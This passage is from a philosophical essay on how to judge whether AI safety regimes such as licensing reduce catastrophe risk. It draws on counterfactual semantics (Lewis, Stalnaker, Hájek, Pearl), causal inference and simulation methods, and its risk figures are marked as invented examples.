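Every figure in the last two rows is correct, given the assumptions, but the choice of versions determined the result. This trick can make either of two options look better, as long as the best version of each is better than the worst version of the other. People can also do it by accident, such as when they imagine their own policy as its designers intended it and the rival policy as officials would really carry it out.

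It also matters how many decisions an option includes. The precautionary principle is, roughly, that decision-makers should not choose a policy with a high enough chance of very serious harm. In her commentary on the survival stories, Kate Vredenburgh points out that what the principle implies for AI depends on whether one applies it to a single decision or a set of decisions. Suppose each new AI system adds an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and the principle rules out anything above 1%. Each system is then acceptable on its own, but a hundred together carry a risk of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and are ruled out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that each decision to continue makes later ones more likely, because society comes to depend on AI, and that anyone applying the principle should take this into account. That would make the risk of a single decision larger than 0.1%,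 but how much larger depends on how many later decisions one attributes to it.

### Does a claim about a coarse option hold for every version?

Someone who says that licensing would lower the risk may mean that every version of it would, or only that the most likely version would. Logicians study a similar ambiguity in sentences with "or". They ask whether "if A or B, then C" implies both "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". Philosophers call this inference simplification of disjunctive antecedents, or simplification for short (the antecedent is the "if" part of the sentence). For example, "If John had taken Syntax or Semantics, he would solve this exercise" suggests that either course would have been enough. Kit Fine raised the problem in 1975, and Donald Nute also published on counterfactuals and similarity that year.

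Simplification conflicts with the standard theory of counterfactuals, which comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On that theory, "if A, then C" is true if C holds in the A-worlds most similar to the actual world. If inspectors are strict in the most similar worlds with licensing, then "if there were licensing, the risk would fall" is true, however badly the other versions turn out. Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, explain why one cannot just add simplification to the theory. Applied to licensing, the argument goes like this:

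1. Suppose that if licensing passed, the risk would fall.
2. "Licensing passes" is logically equivalent to "licensing passes, or licensing passes and every inspector takes bribes". So if licensing passed, or passed and every inspector took bribes, the risk would fall.
3. By simplification, if licensing passed and every inspector took bribes, the risk would fall.

The same argument works with any other condition in place of bribery, so a claim about licensing would have to hold for every conceivable version of licensing. We can avoid this conclusion only by giving up either simplification or the assumption in step 2 that logically equivalent antecedents are interchangeable.

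Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion tested that assumption in an experiment whose results Romoli and colleagues report. Participants saw a light with two switches. The light is on whenever both switches are in the same position, and at the start both are up. They judged sentences about what would happen otherwise:

| Sentence | Responses | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If switch A was down, the light would be off | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
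| If switch B was down, the light would be off | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| If switch A or switch B was down, the light would be off | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be off | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| If switch A and switch B were not both up, the light would be on | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

A switch that is not up is down, so "A or B was down" and "A and B were not both up" are logically equivalent. Yet 69% accepted the sentence with the first wording and only 22% with the second. With "or", people seem to have considered each switch separately, as simplification requires. "Not both up" apparently led many to consider the case where both switches are down and the light stays on. The standard theory implies that they should have ignored that case, because moving two switches is a bigger change than moving one. Ciardelli,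 Zhang and Champollion concluded that theories based on minimal change are mistaken.

That conclusion may be premature. They excluded 38% of their participants for misjudging a control sentence, which suggests that many found the set-up confusing. Romoli and colleagues repeated the experiment with twins on a see-saw, and 98% of those who saw the control sentence judged it correctly. They found the same gap, but people also accepted "Arthur or Bill were not on the left" less often than "Arthur or Bill were on the right". They think the word "not" brings additional possibilities to mind, and they keep the theory of minimal change. When participants answered "indeterminate", 77% explained that there was no right answer, rather than that they didn't know it. That is a sensible view of a coarse option whose versions turn out differently.

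If these results carry over to policy, wording could affect which versions people consider. In the example where developers A and B would each cause the harm alone, the harm is avoided only if both stop. "If A or B stopped" and "if A and B did not both continue" describe the same worlds, but the second wording might make people more likely to think of both stopping.

Simplification also has counterexamples that don't involve "not". Daniel Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* gives the example "If it were raining or snowing in Washington, D.C., it would be raining." That may well be true, but it can't imply that if it were snowing, it would be raining. Lassiter proposes weighting each way of making the antecedent true by its probability, given what we know about causes. If the chance of rain is 2% and the chance of snow is 0.1%, the probability that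 it would be raining is 0.02/0.021, or about 95%. "Not both up" allows three arrangements of the switches, equally likely as far as anyone knows, and the light is off in two of them. The probability that the light would be off is therefore 2/3, which Lassiter thinks may explain why so many people answered "indeterminate".

Lassiter's method is the same kind of weighted average that gave 15% for the licence, and it also shows that the weights depend on how an option would have come about. In another of his examples, two riflemen normally fire at a prisoner when their colonel gives the order. Whether the prisoner would still have died if they had not both fired depends on the colonel. If he can be relied on to give the order, the prisoner would probably still have died, because the most likely explanation is that one rifle jammed. If he is soft-hearted, probably neither man fired and the prisoner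 lived. Similarly, legislators who pass a licensing law after a serious accident might pay for more inspectors than legislators who pass one to quieten their critics. Lassiter describes his formal proposal as speculative and preliminary.

### Several versions of one treatment

Epidemiologists have the same problem even when they have plenty of data. Many studies have estimated that obesity strongly increases mortality. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argue that the causal question in these studies isn't well defined. The studies measure obesity by body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). A man could lower his index from 30 to 25 by exercising, eating less or taking up smoking, and his lifespan would presumably differ in each case. The studies compare people with different indexes without specifying how a person's index would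 change.

Statisticians call the condition that fails here consistency. If person i received treatment t, the outcome that researchers observe must be the potential outcome under t:

Y_i = Y_i(t) if T_i = t.

That requires every realistic way of delivering the treatment to have the same effect on the outcome. Otherwise, as *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* puts it, researchers are "comparing different treatments under the same label". *Extending the sufficient component cause model to describe the Stable Unit Treatment* *Value Assumption* calls these "versions of treatment" and notes that one person may then have several potential outcomes for what looks like a single treatment. The licensing rule is similar. If k stands for the version, there is an outcome Y(1, k) for each k, but Y(1) has no definite value until someone chooses a version. One can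 still define an average,

E[Y(1)] = w₁E[Y(1, 1)] + w₂E[Y(1, 2)] + w₃E[Y(1, 3)],

where the w's are the weights of the three versions.

An average effect found in one setting may not apply in another. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of mothers who start breastfeeding. Some continue for three months and others stop sooner, some also use formula, and some feed breast milk from a bottle. Mothers assigned by a programme to start might continue for a different length of time than mothers who chose to, so their babies might gain a different amount of weight. Similarly, a country that adopts AI licensing under foreign pressure might enforce it less strictly than one that wanted it.

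Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal models, rejects this criticism of the obesity studies. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* he takes Hernán and Taubman to imply that people should blame things they can manipulate, such as soda consumption, and not obesity itself. He thinks obesity has effects of its own, whatever side effects the methods of changing it have. A post on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), compares denying this to concluding from the imperfections of telescopes that stars don't move. Pearl holds that consistency can't fail, because it is a theorem of the logic of counterfactuals, and that it only seems to fail when people confuse "if he were not obese" with some practical method of making him thinner. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019), he adds that the effect of an ideal intervention on obesity, one that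 changes nothing else directly, is worth knowing because it provides information about the effects of things we can manipulate.

Pearl's distinction is useful for understanding how a safety regime works. One might ask, for instance, how much the risk would fall if developers trained half as many untested models, however that came about. But the distinction doesn't justify treating "regulation" as a cause, because strict and weak enforcement are different kinds of regulation, not different ways of bringing about the same condition. A legislator also can't ignore side effects. If her law drives developers abroad, that is part of what she did by voting for it. Pearl himself says that researchers must account for the side effects of practical interventions when they estimate effects.

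### Specify or average

The most direct remedy is to specify who does what under the policy, and by when. Instead of "license AI developers", a proposal might require that from January 2029 a national agency inspect every training run above a certain size within thirty days, with the power to stop it. According to *well defined interventions and causal variable choice*, Holland, Hernán and Taubman, VanderWeele and Woodward all hold that a variable is suitable for causal study only if it has well-defined interventions, though people disagree about what counts as well defined. The consistency condition suggests that a policy is specific enough when the remaining differences between its versions don't affect the risk. If inspections within thirty days and within forty lead to the same risk, the proposal doesn't need to choose between them.

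Specifying a policy in more detail makes the result apply to fewer worlds. Suppose the strict licence depends on five details, and each has an independent 80% chance of getting through lobbying and the legislature unchanged. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 8% figure would then be correct for the proposal but wrong for most of the laws that might result from it. A legislator can decide what the bill says but not how hard the inspectors will work in ten years, so if she quotes only the 8%, she is again picking the best version.

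Averaging accounts for the factors she can't control, and it also lets her measure the value of changing those she can. Suppose she could pay for more inspectors and so shift 0.2 of the weight from weak to strict enforcement, making the supporter's weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The funding would then reduce the average risk by 2 percentage points, from 15% to 13%, assuming that it doesn't also drive more developers abroad.

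But the average depends on weights that may be little more than guesses, and the sceptic's figures show that different guesses can make the effect disappear. The average also hides how much the versions differ, which matters to anyone who particularly wants to avoid the 28% case. And it covers only the versions people have thought of, which was Dung's complaint about the survival stories. If there were a 10% chance of a fourth version with a risk of 60%, the average would rise from 15% to 19.5%, removing nearly all of the licence's benefit.

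## Which world without the regime is most similar to the world with it?

Stalnaker (1968) and Lewis (1973) proposed theories of counterfactuals that seem to avoid the need for guessed weights, because they use only the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. To find out whether a licensing rule prevented a catastrophe, we would ask whether one happens in a world that lacks the rule but otherwise resembles ours as closely as possible.

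### The closest world

The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, traces Stalnaker's version to a suggestion by Frank Ramsey about how people evaluate "if" sentences. As Stalnaker understood it, you add the antecedent to your beliefs, change your other beliefs only as much as consistency requires, and then consider whether the consequent is true. Stalnaker replaced the set of beliefs with a possible world. For him, "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true if C is true in the world most similar to the actual world among those where A is true. For Lewis, it is true if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

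The two definitions give different results when worlds tie. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. A world where both were French seems just as similar to ours as one where both were Italian. Lewis therefore counts both "if they had been compatriots, both would have been French" and "if they had been compatriots, both would have been Italian" as false. Stalnaker assumes that there is always a single closest world. When several seem equally close, he treats the choice between them as arbitrary, and a counterfactual is indeterminate if its truth depends on that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* compares this indeterminacy to the vagueness of colours, where one may hesitate to call a patch either red or not red.

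Suppose two worlds without the licensing rule are equally similar to ours, and a catastrophe happens in only one of them. Lewis would say the claim "without the rule, there would have been a catastrophe" is false, and Stalnaker would say it is indeterminate. On either view, nobody could truthfully claim that the rule prevented a catastrophe.

Lewis also doubted that there has to be a closest world. Suppose a line one inch long had been longer than an inch. However small the extra length, a line with half as much would be more like the actual one, so the worlds get closer without end. Stalnaker replied that tiny differences don't matter in most contexts, and that the closest world is one where the difference is just large enough for people to care about. Hájek thinks the example causes more trouble for Lewis than for Stalnaker. If smaller changes always make a world more similar, then a man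 who had been over seven feet tall would have been less than an inch over, less than half an inch over, less than a third of an inch over, and so on. These can't all be true, because no height over seven feet satisfies them all.

The most similar way for something to happen may be an unlikely one. Budgets come in whole cents, so the closest world where a licensing agency has a larger budget is presumably one where it has one cent more, but nobody who says "with a larger budget, the agency would have caught the fault" is thinking of that world. Hájek gives an everyday example of the same problem, in which you arrive a minute early for an appointment after a long journey. The most similar world where you got lost is one where you got lost very briefly, so it seems that you would still have been on time if you had got lost, even if the only easy mistake on the route was a missed turning that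 would have caused a long delay.

### Nixon's button

Kit Fine raised the best-known objection to Lewis's theory in 1975. If Nixon had pressed the button, it seems there would have been a nuclear holocaust, or at least we can easily imagine circumstances in which there would have been. But if no nuclear holocaust ever happens in our world, then a world where Nixon presses the button and a fault stops the signal looks far more like ours than a world in ruins does. The theory therefore seems to imply that if Nixon had pressed the button, nothing much would have happened.

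The objection matters a great deal for safety regimes. Suppose licensing is in force and no catastrophe has happened. Of all the worlds without licensing, the ones that also escape catastrophe look most like ours, so we would conclude that there would have been no catastrophe anyway. If a catastrophe had happened despite licensing, we would likewise conclude that it would have happened without licensing too. If we judged by this kind of similarity, we would never find that a regime changes whether there is a catastrophe.

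Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that the similarity that matters for counterfactuals differs from the similarity people judge offhand. He proposed to start with counterfactuals we are confident are true and work out which kind of similarity would make them true. He imagined an actual world with deterministic laws, where Nixon never presses the button but the whole system is in perfect working order. He then compared four worlds where Nixon does press it. He used "miracle" to mean an event that breaks the laws of the actual world.

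| World | What happens | Exact match with the actual world | Miracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and the missiles launch | Until shortly before he presses it | One small |
| w2 | Nixon presses the button without any break in the laws, because the past was different | At no time | None |
| w3 | As in w1, but the signal vanishes on its way to the missiles | Until shortly before he presses it | Two small |
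| w4 | As in w3, but every trace of what he did vanishes too | At all times except a brief interval | One small, one enormous |

Lewis wanted w1 to be the closest of these, because what happens there is what we think would have happened. He got that result by ranking four considerations:

1. Most importantly, avoid large, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Next, make the region of exact match as large as possible.
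3. Next, avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters we care about greatly.

The first consideration rules out w4 and the second rules out w2. Worlds w1 and w3 match the actual world exactly over the same region, so the third consideration decides between them. It favours w1, which has one small miracle, over w3, which has two. Civilisation survives in w3, but that is only an approximate similarity, which is considered last.

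Even after the signal vanishes, w3 doesn't match the actual world exactly, because pressing the button leaves traces. Nixon's fingerprints are on it, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is slightly warmer, and Nixon is trembling. Removing all of these traces would take many different miracles, which is why w4 needs such a large miracle. Lewis concluded that a small change is enough to make two worlds diverge, but it takes an enormous one to make them match exactly again. His ranking therefore keeps the past fixed and lets the future change, although it contains no rule that treats them differently.

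Lewis's answer, applied to a safety regime, is to match the two worlds up to the point where they diverge and let ordinary causes operate from then on. On the eve of the vote on licensing, both worlds should have the same developers, models and public opinion, but they shouldn't be made to match afterwards. Suppose that once licensing passes, companies close their own testing teams because government inspectors do the testing. Someone who looks at the world ten years later and simply removes the inspectors will imagine companies with neither inspectors nor testing teams. They will exaggerate what licensing achieved, because without it the companies would probably have kept their teams.

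Some things will still match after the two worlds diverge. An earthquake that destroys a data centre two years later will probably happen in both, because a vote in parliament doesn't affect earthquakes. Lewis was less sure how to weigh approximate similarities that don't follow from the laws in this way. He admitted that some examples suggest they should count a little and others suggest they should count for nothing, and he did not know why.

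Lewis chose his ranking to give the right answer in a case where everyone already knew the answer, because he had stipulated exactly how the launch system worked. Nobody knows as much about what AI developers would do over ten years without a licensing rule. We can use the ranking to decide where to start the comparison, but we need a theory of how companies and governments behave to work out what happens next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that similarity analyses were originally meant to explain the logic of counterfactuals, and that attempts to use them to say when particular counterfactuals are true have met intense criticism.

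### A late change or a realistic run-up?

Lewis let the worlds diverge shortly before the antecedent comes true, which leaves time for a transition. Suppose a match is lying a foot away from the striking surface. If someone had struck it at noon, it would have started moving a little earlier, because it could not cover that foot instantly. The length of the transition is important when the counterfactual is about a law, though it matters little for a match.

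If a legislature rejected AI licensing by a single vote, the simplest comparison is with a world where one legislator changed her mind on the morning of the vote and the rule passed. The two worlds share their whole history until that morning, including every fact about how dangerous the technology is. Any later difference in harm must come from the rule or the way it passed. The comparison also suits someone deciding how to vote, because she can affect only what happens next.

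Lewis thought people normally reason in this way. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But one could also argue that Jim is too proud to ask for help so soon after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis called this second argument back-tracking, because it changes the past to explain why Jim asked. He accepted back-tracking in special contexts, which the words "would have to have" often signal. Usually, though, we keep the quarrel and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride.

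A back-tracking argument about licensing might be that this legislature would never have passed the rule without a serious accident first. If that is true, then in a world where it passes the rule without an accident, nothing in its politics explains why the rule passed. This is a problem because why a law was adopted also affects how well it works. A legislature that passed licensing almost by mistake might underfund the inspectors or repeal the rule a year later. In the earlier example, the supporter gave strict enforcement a weight of 0.5, weak enforcement 0.3 and development abroad 0.2, for an average risk of 15%. If a chance majority made strict enforcement less likely and the weights became 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the risk would be 18%. The rule would then lower the risk from the original 20% by only 2 percentage points instead of 5.

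Real laws also have effects before they pass. During months of hearings, developers might hurry to finish large training runs before they need a licence, or strengthen their safeguards in the hope of avoiding the law. If the two worlds diverge only at the vote, comparing them misses these effects.

A realistic run-up solves these problems but creates a worse one. Suppose that we make adoption plausible by adding an accident that shocks the legislators. Accidents are more common where the technology is more dangerous, so the world with the rule may be a more dangerous world for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule. Some invented figures show what can go wrong:

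| | Risk without licensing | Risk with licensing | Effect of licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier accident | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| Earlier accident | 32% | 24% | −8 points |

Licensing removes a quarter of the risk in both rows. But if we compare the world where an accident leads to licensing (24%) with the world with neither (20%), licensing seems to add 4 percentage points of risk, because its adoption is partly a sign that the world is more dangerous.

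The remedy is to include the accident in both worlds. The legislature debates a bill in each, and the worlds diverge only in the result of a close vote. This keeps the adoption realistic and gives an effect of −8 points, but that is the effect for a legislature that has just seen an accident. A legislator considering the rule in quieter times needs the first row, and she also needs to ask whether a legislature like hers would enforce the rule after passing it.

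Jonathan Bennett's *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* observes that Fine's problem would disappear if we banned miracles from the closest worlds altogether, since the signal from Nixon's button could not then vanish. But under deterministic laws, the closest worlds would then resemble w2, with a past that differs from ours at every moment. Lewis pointed out that the differences might not even shrink further back in time. He credited Bennett with the observation that counterfactuals would then be useless, because we know far too little to work out which of them are true.

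Hájek has a different objection to the late change. Lewis's second consideration favours worlds that match the actual one exactly for as long as possible, which gives strange results when the antecedent could have come true at many different times. In an example from John Pollock, a man leaves his coat in a bar. One potential thief passes at ten o'clock and another at midnight, but neither takes it. On Lewis's ranking, if someone had stolen the coat that night, it would have been the midnight thief, because that keeps the worlds identical for two more hours. In Hájek's own example, he did not click his fingers at any time last year. Lewis's ranking implies that if he had, he would have done it at the last stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve.

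The same reasoning could make any regime look useless. If the legislature had passed licensing sometime in the 2030s, the ranking implies that it would have passed it on the last day of 2039, too late to prevent any harm in that decade. Hájek recommends a "fork time" that comes shortly before the antecedent, but not too shortly. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that we usually imagine a time when the antecedent had its best chance of coming true, such as the height of the Cold War during Nixon's presidency. For a law, that might be the committee stage of a bill that nearly passed. This leaves the exact date vague, which matters little if moving the divergence by a few months doesn't change the result.

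### Is there a principled measure of similarity?

Some people doubt that there is a fact about how similar two worlds are. Lewis conceded part of this. He thought it could be right, depending on the context, to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in the Korean War, or to say that he would have used catapults, "though not to say both together". The same applies to licensing. Someone who keeps the past fixed and someone who back-tracks to an earlier accident may both be right, because they are answering different questions. But neither may compare the risk with licensing in one context to the risk without it in the other. That mistake made the rule look harmful in the example of the accident.

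*Distance Functions are Hard*, an online post about the foundations of AI safety research, considers the claim that if Lincoln had not been assassinated, he would not have been impeached. Lincoln might have survived his wounds, Booth might have missed, or someone might have discovered the plot the day before. The post's author sees no principled way to decide which of these worlds is closest to ours, and suspects that reducing a philosophical problem to finding the right measure of distance is a step in the wrong direction, because the right measure probably depends on our values and so would be as hard to define as the original problem is to solve. One commenter replied that agents with very different goals could probably agree on a measure without any of them giving up much. Another answered that choosing which goals to include is itself a value judgment.

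The licensing example raises the same difficulty as the Lincoln one. The bill could fail because its sponsor fell ill, because companies lobbied against it or because the public lost interest. If lobbying defeated it, the companies might find it easier to defeat the next bill as well, so the three worlds could have quite different futures. Similarity alone doesn't seem enough to choose between them. But people can compare regimes without measuring the distance between every pair of worlds. They need to choose a point of divergence and say how the change comes about, and they can give reasons for both choices. Lewis's ranking also depends less on values than the post's author fears, because a similarity gets little or no weight just for being one that people care about.

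### Does chance make most counterfactuals false?

Hájek defends a more radical view in his draft *Most Counterfactuals are False*. He argues that "if someone tossed this coin, it would land heads" is false of a coin that is never tossed, because nothing settles how a chance event would turn out. On his view, it would be false even if tails had only a one-in-a-million chance. Quantum mechanics appears to leave some tiny chance of a strange outcome almost everywhere, so even "if I jumped, I would come down" is false by this standard.

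Hájek argues that even a very high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. He imagines tossing a coin 100 million times, with a 0.999999 chance of heads on each toss. If a high chance were enough, each toss would land heads, so all 100 million would land heads. But the chance of that is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and we should expect about a hundred tails. By the same standard, it is also true that the tosses would not all land heads, which contradicts the first conclusion.

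AI developers could make this mistake. If each new system adds an independent 0.1% risk, as in the earlier example, it seems reasonable to say that any one system would be safe without a licence, but the chance that 1,000 of them would all be safe is only about 37%.

*Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007), a blog post named after Hájek's paper, summarises his second argument in two steps. First, if there is any chance that A happens without C, then if A were so, C might not be so. Second, "C might not be so" contradicts "C would be so". Stalnaker's account gives a way to resist the second step. He thought "might" in such sentences usually expresses what the speaker doesn't know, so "if John had been invited, he might not have come" means roughly that, for all we know, he would not have come. It could still be true that he would have come.

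Others deny that chance makes counterfactuals false. Mellor (2018) argued in *Chances and Conditionals* that the chance of a single event is compatible with determinism, since hidden factors may settle the outcome, and that counterfactuals can be true even under indeterminism. Stefánsson (2017) proposes in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which do not depend on any other facts. One such fact could settle how the untossed coin would have landed. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism*, and elsewhere he objects that they are mysterious and that there would have to be one for every possible antecedent. They would also be of little use for evaluating a regime, because nobody could observe them.

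Wolfgang Schwarz offers a neater objection. "If the coin were flipped and then landed heads, it would land heads" is obviously true, even though there would have been a chance of tails in that situation too. So a chance of tails can't by itself show that the coin would not land heads. Schwarz still finds Hájek's view attractive and suggests repairing it by appealing to how chancy the coin actually is instead of the chance it would have.

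Boylan writes in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism* that few philosophers accept Hájek's conclusion, but most of his opponents only defend against his argument and assume that his view has unacceptable consequences. Hájek thinks the consequences are minor. We may call France hexagonal although its border isn't a perfect hexagon. Similarly, "if I had dropped the cup, it would have fallen" may be close enough to the truth to be worth saying.

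That defence works for cups but not for catastrophes, whose chances may be far from 0 and 1. In the invented example, neither counterfactual is approximately true, because "without licensing, there would have been a catastrophe" has a 20% chance and "without licensing, there would have been no catastrophe" has an 80% chance.

Lewis had to revise his theory to allow for chance. In a world with enough randomness, all traces of Nixon's button-pressing could disappear by luck, without breaking any law. He added that "quasi-miracles", coincidences so remarkable that they seem arranged, also make a world less similar to ours. Hájek objects that this leads to the gambler's fallacy. If twenty heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle and nineteen would not, then after nineteen heads the next toss would have to be tails. The revision could also distort judgments about safety. Some accidents happen only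 when several independent safeguards fail at once. If such a coincidence counted as a quasi-miracle, the closest worlds without a regime would not contain these accidents, and a regime that prevented only these accidents would seem to prevent nothing.

Hájek's own proposal is to replace similarity with chance. "If A had been so, C would have been so" is true only if the chance of C given A was 1 at the fork time. He also allows claims about other probabilities. "If A had been so, it is p probable that C would have been so" is true if

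ch_t(C | A) = p,

where ch_t is the chance at the fork time t. "Without licensing, a catastrophe would have been 20% probable" can therefore be true even if Hájek is right that chance makes most ordinary counterfactuals false. His scepticism threatens people who say that a regime saved the world, but not those who say that it lowered the risk from 20% to 15%.

Hájek's account still requires someone to choose the fork time, and so to choose between a late change and a realistic run-up. It also requires that there was an objective chance of catastrophe, whereas the 20% quoted for a new technology is usually a degree of belief. And because every world with a positive chance counts, we can't rely on the single closest world and must again average over many worlds.

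## Is it sound to compare two fully specified, maximally similar worlds?

Comparing only two worlds seems to avoid having to guess the probability of each of many worlds. Someone describes in full detail one world with the licensing rule and another that differs only in the rule and its consequences, then checks which contains more harm.

### The case for a single pair

Suppose the two worlds have the same history up to the vote on licensing, the same laws of nature and the same luck in everything the rule doesn't affect. If a catastrophe happens in only one of them, the rule must explain the difference, because nothing else differs except as a result of the rule. This comparison would rule out all the rival explanations that troubled Campbell and Ross in Connecticut. A second Connecticut, identical except that it had no crackdown, would have had the same weather in 1956, the same new cars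 and the same high death toll in 1955. The difference in deaths between the two would be exactly Y(1) − Y(0).

Full specification also makes it harder to compare the best version of one option with the worst version of the other. People who have to describe both worlds in detail and keep them alike can't make the developers reckless in only one, unless the rule causes the recklessness.

Pearl, in *Structural counterfactuals* (2013), turns the idea into a procedure. He represents the world as a model M with two kinds of variable. The background variables, U, are conditions that the model takes as given, and an equation determines each of the other variables. The value that Y would have in background u if X were x is then

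Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u),

where M_x is the model with the constant x in place of the equation for X. There are three steps:

1. **Abduction:** use what actually happened to infer the background.
2. **Action:** set X to x and discard the equation that normally determines it.
3. **Prediction:** recompute the other variables with the same background.

The University of Lübeck's *Counterfactuals* applies the steps to a student called Joe. His exam score is 0.7 times the encouragement he gets, plus 0.4 times the homework he does, plus a background term for everything else. He had 0.5 units of encouragement, did 1 unit of homework and scored 1.5, so his background term is 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. If he had done 2 units of homework, he would have scored 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.90. The imagined Joe has the same encouragement and background term as the real Joe, so he is as similar to him as possible given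 that he did twice the homework.

Comparing one pair of Joes gives the right answer for every student the model describes, because an extra unit of homework adds 0.4 whatever the background is. One pair would not be enough if homework helped rested students more than tired ones.

The procedure also handles the example of Nixon's button. Nixon can press the button without anyone disconnecting the switch, so Pearl leaves the launch system as it was and the missiles launch. He sees this as an advantage over Lewis's theory, because the procedure relies on the mechanisms in the model instead of an abstract notion of similarity.

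Usually the evidence doesn't settle the background, and abduction gives only a probability for each possible u. Suppose that u is a number from 0 to 100 for how hard AI is to control, with every value equally likely. A catastrophe happens if u is above 80 without licensing or above 85 with it, which gives the usual risks of 20% and 15%:

| Background | Without licensing | With licensing | Share of pairs |
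|---|---|---|---|
| u up to 80 | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | 80% |
| u between 80 and 85 | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | 5% |
| u above 85 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 15% |

Suppose licensing was in force for the whole period and no catastrophe happened. Then u was at most 85. Without licensing, there would have been a catastrophe only if u was above 80, so the probability that licensing prevented one is 5/85, or about 6%. No experiment could check this figure. Pearl notes that the same is true of the share of recovered patients who would have recovered without treatment.

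Pearl's procedure compares a single pair of worlds only when the evidence fixes the background completely. Otherwise it averages over many pairs. Pearl relates the procedure to what Lewis called imaging, in which one supposes that something is true by moving each world's probability to the most similar worlds where it is true. When several worlds are equally similar, each receives a share in proportion to its prior probability.

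### Two simulations with the same luck

Researchers can deliberately create matched pairs in simulations. A simulation of an uncertain process, such as customers arriving at a bank, uses a stream of random numbers to decide what happens. To compare two systems, a researcher can run both on the same stream, so that the same customers arrive at the same times. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, call this probably the most widely used way to make such comparisons more efficient.

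The gain is easy to derive. Let Y₁ be the harm in a run with the regime and Y₀ the harm in a run without it. The variance of the difference is

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2Cov(Y₁, Y₀).

If both have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the covariance is ρσ², and so

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = 2σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

With σ = 10, the variance of the difference is 200 if the runs are independent and 20 if ρ = 0.9. To estimate the average difference with a standard error of 1, a researcher would need 200 independent pairs but only 20 matched ones. Matching doesn't change the average difference, which is the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀ however she pairs the runs.

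An example from Eindhoven University of Technology compares waiting times in a system with five machines and one with six. In each of ten matched pairs of runs, the sixth machine shortened the average wait by 0.388 to 0.457. Matching reduced the standard deviation of the difference from 0.029 to 0.022, a much smaller gain than in the invented case. Any one of the ten pairs would still have given roughly the right answer, because each run covered 100,000 waiting times. A run of human history, by contrast, contains at most one catastrophe that ends it.

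In the model with u, the variance of the difference is 0.2875 for independent runs and 0.0475 for matched ones. Reducing the standard error to 1 percentage point would therefore take about 2,875 independent pairs or 475 matched ones. The rule would make a difference in only about 24 of the 475 matched pairs.

Matching can also fail to help. Glasserman and Yao explain that it works best when a change in the random inputs moves both systems' results in the same direction, and when similar inputs lead to similar results. They advise checking what happens when events change order. Suppose licensing delays a product launch until after a cyberattack that would otherwise have followed it. The same attack might then do little damage in one run and a great deal in the other. If such cases were common enough to make ρ equal to −0.5, the variance would be 300, higher than without matching.

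It may be unclear what "the same luck" means. *What is a counterfactual* points out that we can't say whether a player in a dice game would have got the same roll after a different move unless we know how the game uses its random elements. Sharing random numbers is also only one way to link two simulations, and Ehrlichman and Henderson (2008) give simple examples in *Comparing two systems* where other ways do better.

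### Which pair?

A single pair of worlds shows only one of the possible outcomes. In the model with u, 95% of matched pairs show no difference, so someone who examined one pair would probably conclude that licensing is useless. In the other 5% of cases, she would conclude that it is indispensable. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) gives a more extreme example. A psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device to a coin toss, so that heads would destroy the world. If we imagine the coin landing tails, the world where he connects the device looks about as good as the world where he doesn't. The act is terrible because of the 50% chance of heads, which comparing those two worlds doesn't reveal.

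Comparing the risk in each world instead of the outcome solves that problem, but the background may still be unusual. Suppose licensing lowers the risk by 7 points in 80% of possible backgrounds. In the other 20%, the leading developer is exceptionally cautious, and licensing raises the risk by 3 points because the developer relaxes its standards to the legal minimum. The average effect is 0.8 × (−7) + 0.2 × 3 = −5 points. If the actual developer is exceptionally cautious, comparing two worlds that match ours in every detail apart from licensing will show a 3-point increase. That result is right for a legislator who knows how cautious the developer is, but it would mislead legislators in a country with ordinary developers. A legislator who doesn't know can't match the two worlds to the facts, so she has to average over the possible backgrounds.

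Examining more pairs helps if we draw them at random, but not if we choose them by similarity. Suppose weak enforcement is the version of licensing closest to present practice, since inspectors who rarely intervene change little. In the most similar pair, the risk is then 18% with the rule and 20% without it, a reduction of 2 points, although the supporter's average reduction over all versions is 5 points. The supporter thinks strict enforcement is more likely than weak enforcement, but she would pick weak enforcement every time she looked for the closest world. In general, the regime in the world most similar to one without a regime tends to have very little effect, good or bad.

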